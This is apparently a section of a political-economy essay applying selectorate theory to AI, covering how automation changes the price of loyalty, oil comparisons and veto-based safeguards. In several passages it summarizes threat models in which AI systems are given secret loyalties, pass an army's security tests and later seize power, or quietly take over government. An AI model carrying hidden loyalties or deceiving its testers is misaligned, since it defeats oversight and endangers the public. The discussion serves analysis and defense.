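The effect of a resignation depends on who can take over the work. Anthropic's workforce grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, a net gain of about 200 people a month. At that rate, two weeks of growth would offset a hundred resignations, at least in numbers. OpenAI carried on after Meta hired more than 20 of its people, although Meta evidently valued some of them at enormous sums. AI may also take over some of the work. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, notes that since April the list-price value of Anthropic's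 internal use of Claude has exceeded its monthly staff costs excluding stock, though this doesn't show how many employees Claude could replace.

Resignations can make a workforce easier to control. If the employees who object most leave and more willing people replace them, the next questionable order will meet less resistance. An employee who stays and refuses may be able to delay the work or persuade colleagues to refuse too, while one who has left can only speak to outsiders.

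Speaking to outsiders can still be powerful in a democracy. Public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's warning, and voters, courts and customers can put pressure on a company. But neither such warnings nor broadcasts like those in Peru would do much to a ruler who no longer feared the public. Such a ruler would have no need to publish safety reports, so Robinson's old job might not exist.

Under those conditions, a resignation would matter only if it stopped something the ruler needed. If any 35 of the forty drone engineers in the earlier example could keep the control system running, five could resign on principle without grounding any drones, but a sixth resignation would shut the system down.

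## Scenario studies: how far the coalition could shrink and whether promises to its last members hold

If AI could also do the work of the forty drone engineers, the ruler could ignore a sixth resignation. Several studies of advanced AI consider how few people a ruler might eventually need. Nobody has yet seen such a state, so these studies rely on reasoned judgement.

The studies' main arguments also don't come from selectorate theory. *Gradual Disempowerment* and von Knebel, for example, rely on histories of the state and of the vote. They share the theory's premise that people in power look after those they need. But several studies refer to "elites" in general, which blurs the difference between a ruler, a supporter who could bring the ruler down, and a worker who only produces revenue.

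### How few people might be enough

In their study for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar go furthest, arguing that AI could replace even the loyal supporters who had helped a ruler carry out a coup. In selectorate terms, W would then fall to zero, leaving the ruler with no supporters to pay and a challenger with none to win over. They think one person could stage such a coup, even in an established democracy.

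They describe three ways in which AI could make this possible. A head of state could insist that military robots put his or her orders above the law. The head of an AI company could have its systems secretly build a similar loyalty into their successors, so that robots pass an army's security tests and later seize power for the company. Or a few officials could keep an AI that outperforms the best experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking for themselves.

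A plot is also easier to hide when fewer people are involved. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration*, a forum post, points out that a largely automated AI laboratory would have fewer potential whistleblowers. Vladimiro Montesinos lost power because his bookkeeper took a tape, which an automated bookkeeper might not have done.

All this assumes that the AI obeys. Another forum post, *Extreme power concentration*, argues that AI agents could be far more loyal than soldiers or officials. But it assumes that developers will have mostly solved the problem of making AI do what its operator wants, and it admits that this is a big assumption. If they haven't, the ruler will have replaced supporters, whose loyalty had a known price, with machines that money can't keep loyal.

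*Gradual Disempowerment* raises the possibility that nobody would be in charge. Politicians might keep their titles while AI systems advised them on which laws to pass, drafted the laws and carried them out. Selectorate theory is of little use for analyzing that outcome, because it assumes a ruler who wants to stay in power and decides whom to reward.

A few people could also gain control without a coup. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described an America where elections continue and the candidate who offers voters the most material benefits wins. Behind the scenes, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. The public would do better in this scenario than under a coalition of 4,000, because politicians would still need millions of votes. But that protection would last only as long as the oligarchs chose to respect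 elections.

Rival governments and companies are an obstacle to control by so few people. According to the 80,000 Hours article *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent.

Even a tiny coalition might be expensive. In the repeated-play model, a ruler who needed only 24 supporters would still have to pay about $200 billion a year for their loyalty, or $8.3 billion each, no matter how many people could replace them.

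### AI revenue and oil revenue

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare advanced AI with oil. They expect governments and companies to lose their reasons to invest in ordinary people once AI does most of the work, just as oil revenue weakens a ruler's reasons to do so. They also warn that today's power structures could become permanent, because people would no longer be able to rise through their own labour.

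AI may pose a greater danger than oil does in one respect, because it could provide the army as well as the revenue. A ruler with oil still has to share the proceeds with soldiers, who could overthrow the government or stand aside while somebody else does.

In other respects, AI may give a ruler less control than oil does. An oil state owns its wells, but most states that use AI have to buy the chips from abroad. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) reports that a single company in Taiwan made 92 percent of the world's most advanced processors in January 2025. The machines that print the most advanced chips came from a single Dutch firm. A ruler elsewhere would depend on engineers in both places, who are outside the ruler's selectorate and have no reason to fear the ruler's police. Existing chips would keep working for a while after a boycott, so these engineers could harm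 the country's growth more than the ruler's immediate survival.

AI revenue may also be harder for the state to collect. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, imagines a rich family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow its food and keep its house. The family no longer sells cars or pays wages, so the state has no sales, wages or profits to tax. The family also needs hardly anyone to work for it, whereas a feudal lord needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith. Carvalho presents this as part of a worst case, not a forecast. Losing that tax revenue would hurt the public and any ruler who didn't own the machines.

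If powerful AI turns out to be cheap, the comparison with oil becomes weaker still. Small organisations could run their own systems, so the leading companies couldn't threaten to cut anyone off. Carvalho thought this had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025. But cheap AI would also replace workers, so it wouldn't make them valuable to the people in power again.

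Political scientists also disagree about how much harm oil does. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that its political effects may exist only in some places or periods, such as the years after the price rises of the 1970s. The United States and Canada relied heavily on natural resources and remained democratic as they industrialised, and oil arguably financed decades of democracy in Venezuela. These cases fit the wide variation in country data on oil and welfare, and they suggest that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal.

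Von Knebel infers from the Gulf monarchies, where rulers provide a basic level of services, that automated autocracies that did the same might be the most stable of all, because they would also have some popular support. Their citizens might live comfortably but have no way to object if the services stopped.

### Why democracies might last

*AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (Boix 2021) gives reasons to expect less dramatic change in rich countries. Between 1800 and 2007, 69 democracies became dictatorships. Half had an income per person below $2,500, a third had between $2,500 and $5,000, and none had more than $10,000. Boix therefore considers a complete collapse of democracy in a rich country unlikely, although AI could make politics there worse.

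This is partly because people mind taxes less when they are already wealthy, so they have less to lose from an election defeat. Elections also push politicians to respond when a new technology hurts many voters, and they might do so by paying for retraining, redistributing income or blocking the technology. Boix thinks this can keep a democracy stable if the shock isn't too sudden or large.

The historical record is reassuring about ordinary technological change, but almost all the rich democracies in it needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and often soldiers, so we can't tell whether wealth alone would have protected them. Boix also notes that companies needing only a few employees may resist spending on everyone's education and health, and that money has become more important in American politics. The richest 0.01 percent of households gave 10 to 15 percent of contributions in federal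 elections until the early 1990s, and 40 percent in 2012.

Wealth may also protect a democracy only until it starts to decline. Von Knebel cites research by Boese and colleagues which found that economic development made democracies less likely to start declining but didn't help them recover afterwards. Only about a fifth of those that started to decline avoided a breakdown.

The speed of automation is uncertain too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped halfway, a ruler could still depend on specialists for decades. Models also differ widely on which jobs are most vulnerable, according to *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), so it is hard to say which workers a ruler would need longest.

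In 2021, Boix thought it most likely that AI would replace everyone except very highly skilled workers, and cited a study that put jobs involving new ideas among the hardest to automate. That assumption looks weaker now, since Carvalho reports that by September 2024 an OpenAI model was outperforming 89 percent of human competitors in programming contests. If AI can do research before it can repair a power line, the last people a ruler needs could be technicians and electricians instead of scientists.

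New weapons could also make the public more dangerous to a ruler. Von Knebel mentions a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available outside governments within two decades. A ruler who no longer feared strikes by workers might then still have to appease people who could build drones. Terrorists and criminals could get the same weapons, so this check on the ruler would also put the public at risk.

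### Cheaper supporters and newly essential specialists

AI can lower the price of loyalty by supplying substitutes for existing supporters, so each can demand less. But it can also raise the price by creating work that a ruler may have to entrust to very few people, such as training the systems, protecting them from sabotage and keeping them running.

Boix predicts a similar reversal in the labour market. Highly educated workers gain and other workers lose if AI replaces everyone except the most skilled, but both groups lose if it replaces everyone. The ruler may therefore have to pay the last specialists more until AI can replace them too.

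Employers could make this temporary shortage worse. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that firms and individuals will stop investing in skills they expect AI to have soon. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that companies will first stop hiring beginners and then lay off people higher up. If so, nobody will be learning the senior engineers' jobs. Until AI can do those jobs, the existing engineers will have fewer human substitutes than today.

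The bargaining model from earlier shows how much this could cost. In the following examples, AI does all the other work and revenue is again $2 trillion:

| People who can do the remaining work | People the ruler needs | Share of revenue they get together | Each person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 400 | 10% | $50 million |
| 5 | 5 | 83% | $333 billion |
| 5 | 1 | 17% | $67 billion |
| 99 | 1 | 1% | $202 million |

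A ruler who needs one of five specialists pays more in total than a ruler who needs 400 of 4,000 technicians. To cut the cost of a one-person job to 1 percent of revenue, the ruler has to keep 99 people who can do it. Reducing the number of essential jobs therefore saves money only if the ruler also trains enough spare people or finds an AI that can do the last job.

It's hard to keep a reserve of trained people if other countries hire them away. Von Knebel notes that Chinese firms have recruited engineers from Taiwan and South Korea. A ruler can close the border, but a scientist who feels like a prisoner may work badly or commit sabotage, which is hard to detect if only a few people understand the system.

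The people who train AI could also give it secret loyalties of their own choosing. Forethought is mainly worried about company leaders doing this. But a ruler who orders forty engineers to build an army that obeys one person has to trust that none of the forty will secretly make it loyal to someone else. The ruler could use other AI systems to check their work, but would then have to trust the people who built those systems.

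Replacing workers with AI can also transfer their hold-up power to the company that supplies it. Carvalho warns that leading AI companies could stage the equivalent of a national strike by denying a country access to their systems. One supplier can do this without the unity that a strike by thousands of officials requires. A ruler would want to own the company or to have several suppliers that could replace one another.

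Forethought also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, but the recommendation is meant to prevent coups. Buying from several providers works only if a ruler can't carry out a coup with just one provider's systems. If five providers can each run the whole army, a ruler has to win over only one of them. Requiring all five for the army to move would let any of them stop a coup, but it would also let any of them stop the country from defending itself.

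### What a short career does to the price

People who expect AI to replace them have less to gain from loyalty, and they could be replaced soon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could soon produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a skill that would have stayed useful for thirty years would stay useful for three.

Suppose a ruler promises an engineer $1 million at the end of every year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, next year's payment is worth about $909,000 today, and the one after that about $826,000. If the payments continue forever, they are worth $10 million in total. If they stop after three years, they are worth about $2.49 million. To make three years of payments worth as much as the permanent income, the ruler has to pay about $4 million a year.

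This doesn't necessarily quadruple the price of loyalty, because a challenger's promises are just as short-lived. Suppose a challenger offers the same engineer $800,000 a year. The offer is worth $8 million if the job is permanent, but only about $2 million if AI will take over the job in three years whoever is in power. The ruler could then match the offer with a single payment of $2 million, or pay more than $800,000 a year as before. A challenger could promise to halt the automation, but would have the same reasons to continue it after taking power.

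The price of loyalty rises if the alternative is worth as much as before. An engineer might move to a country that will employ engineers for decades. A challenger might also offer one large immediate payment, as in the repeated-play model, where defectors share a whole year's revenue. By accepting it, the engineer would lose only a few years of pay.

We can extend that model to a coalition of 4,000 that AI will replace on a date everyone knows. As before, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. The ruler has to pay each supporter the following amounts:

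| Time until AI replaces the coalition | Selectorate of 80 million | Selectorate of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $50 million | $91 million |
| Three years | $50 million | $174 million |
| Two years | $50 million | $275 million |
| Final year | $500 million | $500 million |

In the final year, supporters have no future pay to lose, so the ruler must match the full $500 million that a challenger can offer each of them. With two years left and a selectorate of 8,000, a defector gets $500 million now and an even chance of another $500 million next year. That chance is worth $225 million today, which brings the defector's total to $725 million. A loyal supporter is certain to get $500 million next year, worth $450 million today, so the ruler must pay each supporter the remaining $275 million now.

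When the selectorate is 80 million, a defector has almost no chance of a place next year, so the price stays at $50 million until the final year, when it rises to the ruler's entire revenue. A challenger would also be especially eager to take over then, because whoever is in power when the machines are ready may never have to pay a coalition again. If no challenger can get access to the money, the real price may be far lower, as it was for the mutineers in Ivory Coast.

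A ruler might try to avoid this by keeping the date secret. Suppose supporters know only that each year has a one in three chance of being their last. With the large selectorate, the ruler must then pay each of them about $200 million a year until the machines take over. This avoids the expensive final year, but it is four times what the ruler would pay in each earlier year if supporters knew the date.

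The low prices in the table also depend on supporters trusting the ruler. A supporter with two years left accepts $50 million only because the ruler has promised $500 million for the following year. If supporters expect the ruler to break that promise, they will want $500 million now, and the coalition will cost $2 trillion a year instead of $200 billion. A ruler who will soon stop needing people therefore has a strong reason to make the promise credible.

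### Payment in advance, shares and vetoes

The simplest solution is for the ruler to pay supporters in advance. Giving each of 4,000 people $10 million would cost $40 billion, or 2 percent of one year's revenue, and would replace a permanent income of $1 million a year. Supporters would no longer risk not being paid, but the ruler would have to trust them to stay loyal, because someone who already has the $10 million can also accept a challenger's offer.

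Both sides would benefit if a third party held the money in an account that opened only after three years of loyal service. The ruler could order a domestic bank to hand the money back. A foreign bank would be safer, although its government might freeze the account, and the ruler could still threaten an engineer's family.

The ruler could also offer coalition members shares in the automated economy, which can keep paying after their owners stop working. Paying 4,000 people $1 million a year forever would cost only $4 billion a year, or 0.2 percent of revenue, a small price for a peaceful transition. But once the ruler no longer needs these people, cancelling their shares saves $4 billion a year and carries little risk.

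The shareholders can foresee this. Suppose an engineer is sure of receiving the money for three years and thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the ruler will honour the shares after that. The shares are then worth about $5 million to the engineer, half their value under a reliable court. The ruler could double the number of shares to make up for the doubt, but that would also double what the ruler could save by cancelling them.

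Japan's samurai faced a similar change in the 19th century. As Carvalho points out, the most skilled swordsmen in the world were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles and artillery. In 1876 the government replaced the samurai's hereditary stipends with bonds, which lowered most of their incomes. Some samurai rebelled the following year, and the new conscript army defeated them. By then the government could replace the samurai as soldiers, so it could impose terms they disliked.

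A council like the one in the earlier example, based on Roger Myerson's work, would also protect its members less. In that example, survival was worth 5 to the ruler, and paying both notables left him with 1. If AI gives the ruler a 95 percent chance of surviving without either of them, cheating both is worth 4.75. The council can still meet and condemn the ruler, but he barely needs its members' support. With these numbers, the council protects them only if the ruler's chance of surviving without them is below 20 percent.

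Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used a similar problem to explain why 19th-century elites gave ordinary people the vote. A crowd that threatens revolution can demand redistribution, but it will eventually go home, and the elite can then break its promise. Extending the vote is more believable than promising redistribution because it gives people power that outlasts the threat. Von Knebel cites a related argument by Ticchi and Vindigni that extending the vote was the most credible way to promise citizens a reward for risking their lives in war.

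By the same logic, key workers should ask for lasting power instead of money. But the vote lasted partly because rulers continued to need people who could riot, strike, fight or refuse to enforce an illegal order. Von Knebel suggests that once elites no longer need citizens for factories and armies, they may come to see the vote as a burden with no benefit. A constitutional guarantee of a council seat for engineers would have the same weakness if the ruler could use machines to disperse the council.

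A more durable arrangement would give the coalition's last members power over the machines. The engineers could build a system that carries out major orders only if several people approve them, and that prevents the ruler from changing this rule alone. The people with a veto would then remain in the coalition even after AI had taken over their work. Forethought's proposals for rules on the legitimate use of AI, audits for secret loyalties and shared access to the best systems are similar, but are meant to protect the public from a coup rather than its supporters from their leader.

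A ruler might accept such a limit if the alternative were paying distrustful supporters $2 trillion a year. The two sides could also agree to share everything among themselves. A veto for 4,000 engineers protects the other 80 million people only if enough engineers are willing to use it on the public's behalf, or if the public has vetoes of its own.

The timing matters as much as the design. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after highly capable AI arrives are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. An engineer who will be needed for another three years can refuse to finish the system until it includes a veto, but can only ask for one once the system works.
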